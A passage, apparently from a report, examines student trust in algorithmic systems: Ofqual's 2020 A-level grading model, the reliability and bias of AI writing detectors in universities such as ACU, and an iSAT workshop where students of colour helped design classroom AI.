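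The effect of this rule varied widely by subject. In German, about 70% of schools had entries small enough for the teachers' grades to stand, and the share of grades at A or above ended up 15.8 percentage points over the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools had entries that small, and the share was half a percentage point over. Ofqual had considered offsetting these higher grades by lowering everyone else's, but decided that this would be unfair to pupils in larger classes.

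### A strong pupil at a school with no past top grades

By the same test, the top-ranked pupil in a class of 20 could get an A* only if her school's predicted share of A*s was at least 2.5%.

In a hypothetical school, nobody has got an A* in the subject for three years, and all the pupils were in the fifth of the ten national bands, just above the middle. This year's class of 20 is the same except for one girl, whose GCSE results put her in the top band. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of top-band pupils got an A*, against 0.5% of those in the fifth band. She therefore raises the class's predicted share of A*s from 0.5% to 2.28%. If everyone has earlier results on record, r is 1, and the formula gives 0 + 1 × (2.28 − 0.5) = 1.78%. That is too low for anyone in a class of 20 to get an A*, so she gets an A, even if her teacher ranked her first and was sure she would get an A*.

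If one of the school's previous 60 pupils had got an A*, the past share would be 1.67%, the predicted share would be 3.45%, and the same girl would get her A*.

Ofqual stressed that no pupil's own earlier results dictated her grade. This was accurate, but it was also the problem for a pupil in a class of 20, whose GCSEs counted only as one-twentieth of the class average. Ofqual also pooled each school's results from the past three years, so a school whose results had risen each year got no credit for the trend.

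Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the variation between examiners in a normal year. But the test assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, and an error of one grade can lose a student a university place.

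### Whose grades fell

The model lowered about 281,000 (39.1%) of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades dropped by one grade, but about 25,000 dropped by two or more.

According to the popular account, the algorithm lowered the grades of poor students but not rich ones. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020), for example, reported a greater drop for poorer pupils. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) contains the relevant figures and divides students into three groups of roughly equal size by an index of deprivation. The table gives the percentage of entries that reached each grade in the most and least deprived groups.

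| Grade | Source of grades | Most deprived (%) | Least deprived (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 2019 exams | 20.0 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| A or above | Teachers, 2020 | 31.4 | 39.7 | 8.4 |
| A or above | Model, 2020 | 21.0 | 28.3 | 7.3 |
| C or above | 2019 exams | 72.6 | 80.3 | 7.7 |
| C or above | Teachers, 2020 | 85.0 | 89.3 | 4.3 |
| C or above | Model, 2020 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 6.4 |

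At grade C, the model cut the most deprived group's share by 10.4 points and the least deprived group's by 8.3, as the popular account suggests. At grade A, contrary to that account, the least deprived group lost slightly more. The model's gaps between the groups were a little narrower than those in the 2019 exams at both grades, while the teachers' grades would have widened the gap at grade A. Ofqual warned against firm conclusions, partly because schools differed in how generously they had graded. Its later research, summarised in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), found that the model's grades stayed closer than the teachers' grades to past differences in results between groups.

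The share of entries graded A or above fell from 23.4% to 22.0% among students with special educational needs but no formal statement of them, while it rose among students without such needs. Ofqual described the fall as very small, and the gap between students with and without special needs had also changed between 2018 and 2019.

The comparison by type of school is better evidence for the critics. The share of entries graded A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at state comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. The rule for small classes probably explains much of this, since private schools tend to teach smaller groups and colleges larger ones. Colleges have the clearest grievance. The difference between private schools and comprehensives is weaker evidence because the share grew by about a tenth at both, from 43.9% and 19.8% respectively,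 and comprehensives gained slightly more at grade C or above.

Stable gaps between groups show that the model did not make inequality between them much worse, but the gaps would have been just as stable if it had given unfair grades to thousands of students in every group. They held steady because Ofqual designed the model to reproduce past results, including whatever was unfair about them.

### What Ofqual asked the public

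Ofqual consulted on its proposals through a 42-question online questionnaire between 15 and 29 April. Its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) analyses the 12,623 responses. Parents sent 4,325, teachers 3,849 and students 1,939, or 15%. Of these students, 943 said they were in Year 11 or above, when pupils normally take these exams, and another 486 were private or home-educated candidates. About 1.2 million young people were waiting for grades. The published breakdown sorts respondents by role, not by income, ethnicity or disability, so it doesn't show whether the pupils with most at stake took part. Pupils without a computer or a decent internet connection at home would have found it hardest to answer an online form during lockdown.

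By then the largest decisions had gone. Ministers had cancelled the exams, chosen calculated grades, and told Ofqual to keep the results in line with earlier years. The questionnaire covered what remained:

- whether exam boards should collect teachers' grades and rank orders
- whether pupils in Year 10 or below who had entered early should get grades
- how to use statistics to correct generous or harsh teachers, and whether a school's recent improvement or decline should count
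- on what grounds anyone could appeal
- whether there should be exams in the autumn

Collecting grades and ranks had the support of 82% of respondents overall, but 65% of students. Among students in Year 11 or above, 64% agreed and 24% disagreed. One student objected that ranking was too subjective where everyone was a high achiever. A parent who supported the plan worried only that a plain ranking would not let a teacher show that a child was "a long way above their immediate cohort". Ofqual therefore had a written warning in April about the problem faced by the girl whose school had no A* in its past results.

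Ofqual did change some of its plans in response to feedback. It had first meant to leave out pupils in Year 10 or below, but reversed this before the questionnaire opened, after schools, parents and others complained. After talking to equality organisations, it gave head teachers much fuller guidance on avoiding bias. It also widened the grounds for appeal, having first proposed to allow appeals only if a school had sent the wrong data or an exam board had made a mistake. Whittaker (2020) reports in *Exams 2020* that schools could eventually also appeal if past results were not a reliable basis for predicting that year's.

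None of these changes affected the national spread of grades or the use of a school's past results to predict its pupils' grades. This was consultation in the narrow sense, and Arnstein's complaint about surveys applies because people were answering without knowing what the options meant. Agreeing that teachers should rank their pupils did not mean agreeing that the third-ranked pupil could be denied an A* because of the school's 2018 results.

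Pupils could not have worked this out later either. Before the results came out, Ofqual told head teachers in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it was important for the arrangements to be "fully transparent" and pointed them to a film and a factsheet, but said it would publish the precise details of the model on results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation lists the regulators' reasons for waiting: they were short of time, did not want to make students anxious, and feared that schools would change their grades if they knew the method. The last reason no longer applied once schools had sent in their grades in early June, two months before the results.

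### Results day, protests and appeals

Pupils received their grades on 13 August, many of which were lower than their teachers had proposed. Universities were confirming or withdrawing places the same day. Over the following days, students demonstrated outside the Department for Education in London, and some chanted against the algorithm. On 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for a formal review of the models.

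The appeals system handled these complaints poorly. Schools had to bring the appeals, and their pupils' university places could be gone before an exam board replied. A pupil who thought her teacher had ranked her too low was even worse off. Mondaq's *Coronavirus* (2020), a legal briefing for schools, explains that she would have needed to know her grade or rank to challenge it before the school submitted it. Grades and ranks were kept secret to protect teachers from lobbying, so pupils could not contest the judgement that counted most. They could sit an exam in the autumn, but the university term would already have begun.

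On 17 August, Ofqual told the exam boards to issue new grades. Each student got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021). TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that about two-thirds of A-level students had at least one result upgraded. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used different models, also went back to grades based on teachers' judgements.

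In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had at first advised ministers to hold the exams with social distancing. He said it had been a mistake to believe that the public would ever accept calculated grades.

The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had acted with integrity and that any model would have struggled to win public confidence in the circumstances. But it also found avoidable faults. The regulators had not fully explained how uncertain the results were, and had let too few outside experts scrutinise the method. They had checked the output mostly for large groups, with little human review of individual cases before results day, although they could have predicted complaints about pupils graded far below their teachers' predictions. When they tested whether the public would accept the model, they asked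 mainly about the process, not about how it might affect individuals. According to the review, a key cause of the anger was the belief that the model had hurt poorer students, even though the regulators' own analyses had found no widening of attainment gaps.

The evidence on trust is thinner than the case's reputation suggests. The statistics regulator drew on meetings with the exam regulators and on published documents, so its review shows more about how officials worked than how students felt. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* (2020) quotes a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, who said that the lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened public trust in statistics. This was her expert judgement and wasn't based on a survey. People did become much keener to be heard. When exams were cancelled again in 2021, the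 consultation on how to replace them drew 100,597 responses in two weeks, according to Ofqual (2021), eight times as many as the year before. By then, the education secretary had promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

Whether the students' distrust was warranted depends on what they had expected of the model. They could have relied on it to keep national results near those of earlier years without widening the gap between rich and poor. But Ofqual had told students that they would get the grade they would most likely have achieved, and the model was not built to estimate that grade for a student unlike her school's past students.

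### Could participation have repaired it?

Participation could have fixed some of the model's faults. The parent who wrote in April had already identified the worst one. To address it, teachers could have flagged pupils who were far stronger than anyone their school had recently taught, and exam boards could have looked at those pupils' work. Reviewers could also have checked every grade that the model lowered by two or more. At A level, that would have meant fewer than ten grades per school on average, a heavy but feasible workload for one summer. If Ofqual had shown pupils some invented results in May, including the girl's, and asked whether they would accept them, it might have heard their objections privately before the public protests.

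The algorithm aimed to hold the proportion of grades at A or above to its 2019 level. Teachers had awarded about 90,000 more of these grades than that proportion allowed, so any method with the same aim had to take away roughly that number. A committee of pupils could have changed only which students lost them. Treating outliers more carefully, for example, would have helped the girl with the A* but moved someone near a boundary down a grade.

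Pupils might have said that they would rather let grades rise in a year like 2020, and in August the government in effect agreed. But not all of them would have been right to want this. Ofqual's main argument for a common standard was fairness between pupils in the same year, because some schools had graded much more generously than others. Its interviews with teachers support this, showing that some schools had adjusted their grades to fit past results before submitting them and others had not. The government's reversal favoured the schools that had not adjusted. A pupil whose school had already lowered her grade had nobody to protest against, and she now competed for university places with pupils whose schools had assumed that everyone would have a good day.

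The government had to choose between steady national standards, equal treatment across schools and justice to individuals, and it did so in the 13 days between cancelling the exams and writing to Ofqual. Students would have needed a voice in that decision to affect the aim. A frank consultation in April could still have made the conflict public with four months left to deal with it. Ministers might have kept the aim anyway, but they would have had to defend it to the people it would disadvantage.

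## AI detectors, false accusations and lost trust

Ofqual's model graded pupils partly on the results of earlier pupils at their school. An AI detector also judges a student by other people's work, because it checks for features more common in AI text than in human writing. When it wrongly flags an essay, a student who did the work has to defend themselves against the accusation.

Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), found that 43% of US public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 regularly used AI detectors. Some teachers use them without their district's support. NPR (2025) describes a teacher in Prince George's County, Maryland, who suspected a pupil of using AI and reportedly changed their mind after a meeting. The district said the teacher had used a detector independently and that it advises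 staff not to rely on such tools.

### How detectors estimate authorship

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes roughly three kinds of detector. The oldest kind measures how predictable a text is. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, calculate a probability for each possible next word, and chatbots tend to produce likely ones, so the detector scores a predictable essay as more likely to be AI-written. A newer kind makes finer comparisons, for example between the probabilities that two language models give the same text. The third kind is a classifier, which developers train on large collections of human and AI writing so that it learns whatever features separate the two.

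The usual measure of predictability is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N) / N)

N is the number of words, and each P is the probability that the language model gave a word based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, and if every word had a probability of 1 in 50, it would be 50. AI text tends to have low perplexity. Chambers and Kelley (2026) explain in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that it also tends to have low "burstiness", meaning that its sentences vary little in length and structure. But people can write like this too. A student with a small English vocabulary, or one filling in the standard parts of a lab report, may well choose the words that a language model would predict.

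Many universities already used Turnitin's software to find plagiarism when the company added an AI detector in 2023. The detector looks for highly predictable language, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*. Australian Catholic University's staff guide, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, explains that the detector's score is the percentage of the work that the software attributes to AI. A score of 84% can easily be misread as an 84% chance that the student cheated.

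A student can check a plagiarism match herself, because Turnitin's similarity report links a suspicious passage to its apparent source. She can then show that she quoted the source properly or that both texts use a stock phrase. An AI detector has no source to link to, because a chatbot generates new text. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* gives the lack of a source for comparison as one reason for pausing the detector's introduction. A student accused of using AI can offer only indirect evidence, such as drafts and notes, and the teacher has no direct evidence either.

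Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, that does not prove misconduct. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out that a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

### Two groups of 1,000 essays

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of students' own essays that it wrongly flags. Teachers, however, need to know what share of the flags are wrong. The example below uses made-up rates to show how much the two figures can differ. Two groups each submit 1,000 essays, including 100 written by AI. The detector catches 80 of those 100 in each group, but its false-positive rate is 1% in group A and 10% in group B.

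| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Students' own essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| All flags | 89 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 53% |

Flags are usually right in group A but wrong slightly more than half the time in group B, and the teacher sees the same label in both cases. If the vendor tested its detector on the two groups together, it could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 5.5%, even though neither group has that rate.

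The result also depends on how many students use AI. If AI wrote only 20 of group A's essays, about 10 of the group's 26 flags would be wrong. If AI wrote half of group B's essays, only 50 of that group's 450 flags would be wrong. Widespread cheating makes each flag more likely to be correct, but an honest student in group B still faces a 10% risk of a false flag on each essay. Over ten essays, her chance of at least one false flag would be 65% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since her writing style carries over from one essay to the next. If the errors are related, fewer students would get a false flag, but some of them would get several.

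The Hawk, the student newspaper of Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia, reports that in 2023 Turnitin put its false positive rate at under 1% for documents in which the software attributed at least 20% of the text to AI, and at about 4% for single sentences. At 4%, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two flagged sentences on average, so a low score is weak evidence that a student used AI. The university's tests put the detector's accuracy between 50% and 75%.

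Detectors also miss a lot of AI text. Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 of them in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the tools classified about 20% of AI-generated texts as human. That share rose to 52% when someone had edited the text by hand, and to 71% when paraphrasing software had reworded it. A student who knows how to disguise AI text therefore has a good chance of avoiding detection, while an honest student whose plain style could be flagged may see no reason to change her writing.

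### Writers in a second language

Most claims that AI detectors are biased go back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

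Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding word choices, and the false-positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. This is good evidence that these detectors were reacting to simple wording. It also means that a second-language student could have used AI to make her own essay less likely to be flagged as AI-written.

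The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two sets of essays differed in topic as well as in their writers' first language, because one set was by teenagers writing for an American school and the other by adults practising for a language test.

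Newer research has not found the same bias everywhere. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) studied essays in Czech. A commercial detector, Plagramme, wrongly flagged 2% of a sample by non-native writers and 1% of a sample by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance. It flagged none of 29 proficient non-native writers and one of 29 older native pupils. The non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than the native writers'. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so, and Czech's many word endings leave room for such mistakes.

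Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Al Ali and colleagues stress the improvement, and the rate is well under half the earlier average, but a gap that large would still make the detector unusable for the TOEFL writers. Perplexity had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores on these essays, so it doesn't explain the gap, and the researchers could not identify what does.

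Detectors can pick up odd signals. A Czech detector that the same researchers trained seemed to do better on native children's essays than on non-native ones. The cause was the non-breaking space, an invisible character in the children's files. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector's accuracy on those essays fell from 71.6% to 42.4%.

Park and colleagues compared 135,389 academic texts by non-native writers with versions whose English had been professionally edited, rather than comparing different groups of writers. On texts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written, the false-positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The texts include no native writers' drafts, so the results do not measure bias against second-language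 writers. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts.

Some commercial detectors now rarely label human writing as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT existed, and both had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results also counted. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Neither paper gives a rate for second-language students, and the second tested web pages rather than coursework.

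The general claim that AI detectors are biased against second-language writers is therefore no longer accurate. Students at one university may have good reason to distrust its detector, while another university may use one that rarely flags work wrongly. Students can know which kind they face only if their university says which detector it uses, which labels it acts on, and how often the detector errs on writing like theirs.

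*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student in England who spoke English as a second language and told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The student complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales, which partly upheld the complaint. It found, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

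### Race, disability and the fear of accusation

The best-known figures on racial differences in false accusations come from *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American non-profit Common Sense Media. The survey covered 1,045 people aged 13 to 18 and their parents in March and April 2024, according to Semafor's *Black teenagers twice as likely to be falsely accused of using AI* (2024). About 10% of the teenagers said their work had been wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Klein's *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2024) reports that the figure was 20% among Black teenagers, 10% among Hispanic teenagers and 7% among white teenagers.

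Madden and colleagues suggested that detection software, and the way teachers use it, may be widening existing gaps in school discipline, but the results don't show that software was responsible. According to Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024), the teenagers said that teachers had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, which a teacher can do on a hunch, without using software. Nobody checked the teenagers' accounts against their essays. Black and Latino teenagers used generative AI for a wider range of activities than white teenagers did, which could have attracted suspicion, but this can't easily explain why Black teenagers reported twice as many false flags as Hispanic ones. Teachers may have been quicker to suspect Black students, in which case a better detector would solve only part of the problem.

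Only one study has directly tested a detector on disabled writers, and its evidence is rather weak. Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations, which they attribute to their formal or repetitive style. Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and comparable general forums, and ran them through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. After the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, the detector is obsolete, and the researchers could only guess which writers were autistic. The likely autistic writers' posts did not have lower perplexity or burstiness, so the usual explanation for why detectors flag second-language writers does not seem to apply.

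Students with disabilities worry more about AI in general. The Center for Democracy and Technology's survey included 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. Of those with an individualised education programme or a 504 plan (the two main formal support plans for disabled pupils in American schools), 39% agreed with the statement "I worry that an AI tool will treat me unfairly", compared with 25% of other students. The statement covers every kind of AI tool, so the result doesn't show how many students had detectors in mind.

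Fear of accusation extends well beyond these groups. RAND's December 2025 survey covered 1,214 people aged 12 to 29, according to MeriTalk. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that 64% of the high-school students worried about being accused of using AI to cheat. Among college students, 86% believed that their teachers were checking for AI, according to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway*. Most of the students in the survey used AI for homework, so some must have worried about being caught rather than falsely accused. Others may not have known whether they were breaking a rule. In the CDT survey, only 22% of students said that their school had told them when they could use AI on assignments, and 17% said that it had explained the punishment for misusing it.

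### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) warned its staff about false positives from the beginning but later asked students to prove their innocence. In 2023 it made unauthorised AI use a separate form of misconduct. The rule covered translation and paraphrasing tools as well as chatbots, which made it stricter in practice for students working in a second language. ACU's *Key Academic Integrity Policy Update* told staff that Turnitin was about to release its detector, that they should use it cautiously, and that students would not see the result.

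Guidance from May 2024 went further by barring staff from referring a student for investigation on the AI score alone. They needed further evidence, especially when the score was below 20%. The guidance listed other signs to look for. Some are useful, such as invented references, which anyone can look up. Others are not, such as "absence of typographical errors", which also fits the work of any student who proofreads.

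ACU recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct across its nine campuses in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. These figures come from internal documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC and reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). They count cases, so the number of students may be lower. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but did not say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

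These numbers are hard to reconcile. If there were 6,000 referrals and 90% concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If the other half of the confirmed breaches came from those 600, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Another 1,500 referrals were dismissed. That leaves about 3,300 referrals, more than half, with some other outcome. ACU has a lesser finding called "poor academic practice", which might account for many of them, but the leaked total could also be too high.

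The share of cases dismissed does not measure false accusations either, because an investigator can dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence, and an innocent student might accept a minor penalty to avoid months of waiting.

Students told Bergin that they heard of the allegations at the end of the semester, had little time to reply and then waited months. Integrity officers asked for handwritten and typed notes and for internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had since ended. The university could make a student repeat a unit, so students felt unable to refuse. One paramedic student, whose essay had an AI score of 84%, submitted dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked for the university's evidence, it sent a copy of the essay without the detector's highlighting.

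A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her. Meanwhile, her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She believes this is partly why she did not get one, although no employer seems to have confirmed it.

Broadley said that ACU had immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin score was the only evidence, but the ABC's documents indicate that the university regularly relied on the report alone. Both could be partly true, because even a case that investigators later dismissed would have begun with an email accusing the student. The rule against relying on the score alone did little to help students who did not know that the university had no other evidence.

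On 12 March 2025, Australian Catholic University (2025) told staff that it would turn off the detector on 17 March, initially as a pilot. It cited "thorough consultation" and several concerns. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA, lists these as the tool's reliability, its failure to catch some AI text, its lack of transparency to students and its inability to tell light AI assistance from full AI authorship. According to Bergin, internal documents show that the university had known about problems with the tool for more than a year.

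Bergin's report mentions no student involvement in the decisions to use the detector and later drop it. Students who tried to complain about the misconduct process said the university ignored or dismissed them. A student representative on a committee in 2023 could have asked why accused students were not allowed to see the detector's result, even without being able to measure its error rate. Switching the detector off did not end the accusations, because staff could still refer students on other evidence. In September 2025, one student posted online about an allegation of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate, and asked how else anyone was supposed to write one.

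### When teachers use AI without saying so

Students also catch teachers using AI. Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University in Boston, noticed a stray "ChatGPT" citation in her business professor's lecture notes, according to Fortune (2025). The syllabus barred students from unauthorised AI use. She objected that he was "telling us not to use it" while using it himself, according to The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*. She filed a formal complaint about the undisclosed AI use and other aspects of his teaching, and asked for a refund of the course's tuition, which was more than $8,000.

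The professor admitted using several AI tools and agreed that teachers should be open about it. He said he had posted the material online and had not used it in class, according to The Huntington News, a student newspaper at Northeastern. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1071* records that he regretted not reviewing the material more carefully, and that the university reportedly granted no refund.

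A university can reasonably have different rules on AI for students' essays and lecturers' notes, because only the essays have to show what their writer has learned, and AI can make them unreliable evidence of that. This weakens Stapleton's complaint about hypocrisy. Her stronger complaint is that she was paying for a professor's expertise and could not tell how much of it had gone into the notes. Like a student facing an AI-detection score, she could not see how someone had arrived at a result that mattered to her.

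Many students object to teachers' use of AI itself, not only to secrecy about it. In the CDT survey, about half of students and half of parents agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. Half of students also agreed that using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher, with 56% agreeing among those who reported many uses of AI in their classes, compared with 46% to 48% among the rest. Neither statement mentions disclosure. A student who thinks that good teachers don't use AI might trust her teacher less after learning that he uses it, at least at first, although she would have better information for judging him.

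### What might restore trust

The usual recommendations are human review, a right of appeal and disclosure by both students and teachers. Universities have adopted these measures more often than they have tested whether the measures increase students' trust.

Turnitin itself recommends human judgement and says its score should not be the only basis for action against a student. Arcadia University, an American university that decided in 2026 to keep the detector, tells instructors to treat the score as a reason to look further and to talk to the student. The dismissals at ACU suggest that human review can stop some weak cases, but they do not show that it restored anyone's trust. A review that takes six months can also do harm.

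The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* compares the depression, anxiety and stress of 22 students who had been through misconduct investigations with those of more than 1,000 other students. The investigated group is small, and not all the accusations were about AI. But the finding supports reviewing the evidence before telling a student about an accusation, which would spare that distress to students whose cases rest only on an AI detector's score.

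Human reviewers also need evidence to review. A University of Melbourne student told the university's student union that the only question they were asked at their hearing was whether they could think why their writing had come up as AI-generated. The student said someone at the hearing then acknowledged how unreliable the detection technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week. The student got the right result, but the hearing could have done little to show them that the university had a good reason to hold it.

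The evidence for appeals is more general and comes from the 1990 laboratory experiment by Lind and colleagues on having a voice in decisions. The experiment supports appeals against AI accusations only indirectly, and it favours a hearing before the verdict over an appeal afterwards, because speaking before the decision had the larger effect. Students have asked for appeals, and the STUDENTS FIRST Act, a bill that American students drafted, includes a right of appeal. To make appeals useful, CAQA recommends that institutions show students any detector report they rely on and track outcomes for different groups. Tracking outcomes would also help a university discover whether it has a group B.

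Disclosure is harder to get right. University students have accepted it for themselves and asked for it from their teachers, but it works only if students can safely be honest. When the student in England volunteered that they had looked up synonyms, the panel used this as its evidence. At ACU, a student who admitted to using an unauthorised translation tool would have been confessing to misconduct. A university that wants students to disclose their AI use first has to decide which uses it will not punish and tell students what they are.

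Some universities have switched off their AI detectors. The University of Cape Town stopped using Turnitin's AI score from October 2025 because, it said, continued use risked "compromising student trust and academic fairness" (Cape Times, 2025). The University of New England, in Australia, switched off its detector in February 2026 as part of a wider change to assessment. Students there may now use AI freely in "learning tasks", and they show what they can do without it in separate supervised tasks. This removes the need to guess who wrote an essay at home, but more of a student's marks may depend on how well she performs under supervision.

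## Young people of colour designing classroom AI in the United States

The National AI Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT) asked high-school students for ideas before it had settled on a design, whereas students first encountered Ofqual's grading model and Turnitin's AI detector after they had been built. The US National Science Foundation funds the institute, which began work in 2020 and whose director is at the University of Colorado Boulder. It develops "AI Partners", software that supports small groups of pupils working together in class. The software has to listen to pupils' conversations to help them, so they must give up some privacy to use it.

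### Five days in July 2021

*Engaging Youth in Envisioning Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* (Chang, Philip and colleagues, 2022) describes the institute's first Learning Futures Workshop, which ran online for three hours a day. The researchers planned it with Project VOYCE, a youth advocacy organisation in Denver, and focused on recruiting students of colour. They chose 30 students from California, Colorado and Oklahoma through an application that asked why the workshop interested them. Twelve of the students identified as Asian American or Pacific Islander, seven as Latinx, six as African American, two as Native American and two as white. Each student received $300, or $20 an hour.

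The group was less varied in other ways. Its members had all volunteered to talk about AI, and they needed a computer, a microphone and a camera to take part. Many described themselves as the motivated students in their classes who end up doing most of the group work.

The first two days were lessons. Students listed the AI in their phone apps and learned how a model finds patterns in data and applies them to new people. One example, described in Chang et al.'s 2025 paper on the same workshop, was a shop that works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The students also discussed cases of bias and misuse, including the New York police's robot dogs.

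On the third day, small groups described ideal collaboration, compared it with their own classes and proposed ways AI could close the gap. On the fourth day, they filled in a worksheet for their favourite proposals, describing what the AI would do, what it would have to infer about people and what data it would need. Beside each answer, students wrote what the AI should not do, infer or collect.

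On the last day, students used a form of theatre adapted from the Brazilian director Augusto Boal. They wrote and acted out scenes of group work that included an AI assistant. Others then stepped in to replace the assistant and play it differently.

### What the students wanted and refused

Most of the proposals were about getting on with other people. One student called group work in her classroom "dreadful many times". Students suggested an AI that would match them with work partners, a "Tinder but for friends", a bot that called out microaggressions and a "hypeperson" that praised people's contributions. They wanted to choose how an AI partner behaved and to be able to turn it off. One student, Kelly, liked the idea of an AI that knew her culture and talked like her friends, but another, Juan, found it "very scary" that a computer might hold so much information about him (both names are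 pseudonyms).

Several students said an AI at school should collect nothing about their lives outside school, especially not whom they were dating. These limits shifted as they talked. Sam would have let the AI know about a health problem if that was why he was late. Melinda pointed out that her school already knew she was in therapy, though she still found the idea "kind of sketch".

Chang et al. explain these shifts with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that people judge a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms they share it. Suppose a student makes a remark to a classmate. A listening AI might rate whether the remark helped the group, then send the teacher the rating without the student's name. The student's choice to share the remark with the classmate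 does not determine whether the teacher may have the rating, with or without the name.

The students called the worst breach "snitching". One of them, Stephen, predicted that if an AI reported private conversations, someone "would just smack that thing". Yet one of their most common proposals was an AI that kept disruptive students on task, and they thought it would be useless unless it could report people. As they replayed one scene, they let the AI deduct marks, then call the teacher, and finally call parents. One student suggested sending teachers a transcript of everything.

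The workshop's most useful finding was that students contradicted themselves because they had designed the strict AI for other people. When facilitators asked whether they would want it to supervise them, they said it would be intrusive, and many recognised that chatting off-task helped them build friendships and learn. Nearly every group held such contradictory views. This qualifies the argument from knowledge, because the students knew that pupils would resist the tool, but their first answers would have led a designer to build it. Chang and Philip's team warn that a product focus group could easily make this mistake. The facilitators exposed the contradiction by comparing what students had said on different days, which would be harder in a single-day event such as MIT's design workshop for high-school students.

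The institute recruited by race and did not seek out students with poor marks or a record of getting into trouble. These "other" students are the most likely to face a strict AI, and they may have had nobody in the workshop to speak for them.

### From workshop to software

According to D'Mello, Biddy and colleagues, in *From learning optimization to learner flourishing* (2024), iSAT first imagined an AI that would keep groups together and on track. Students persuaded the institute to drop this idea, but they struggled to describe good collaboration beyond what they had seen at school. For a later workshop, the institute took high-school students to a housing cooperative, whose residents run their home together.

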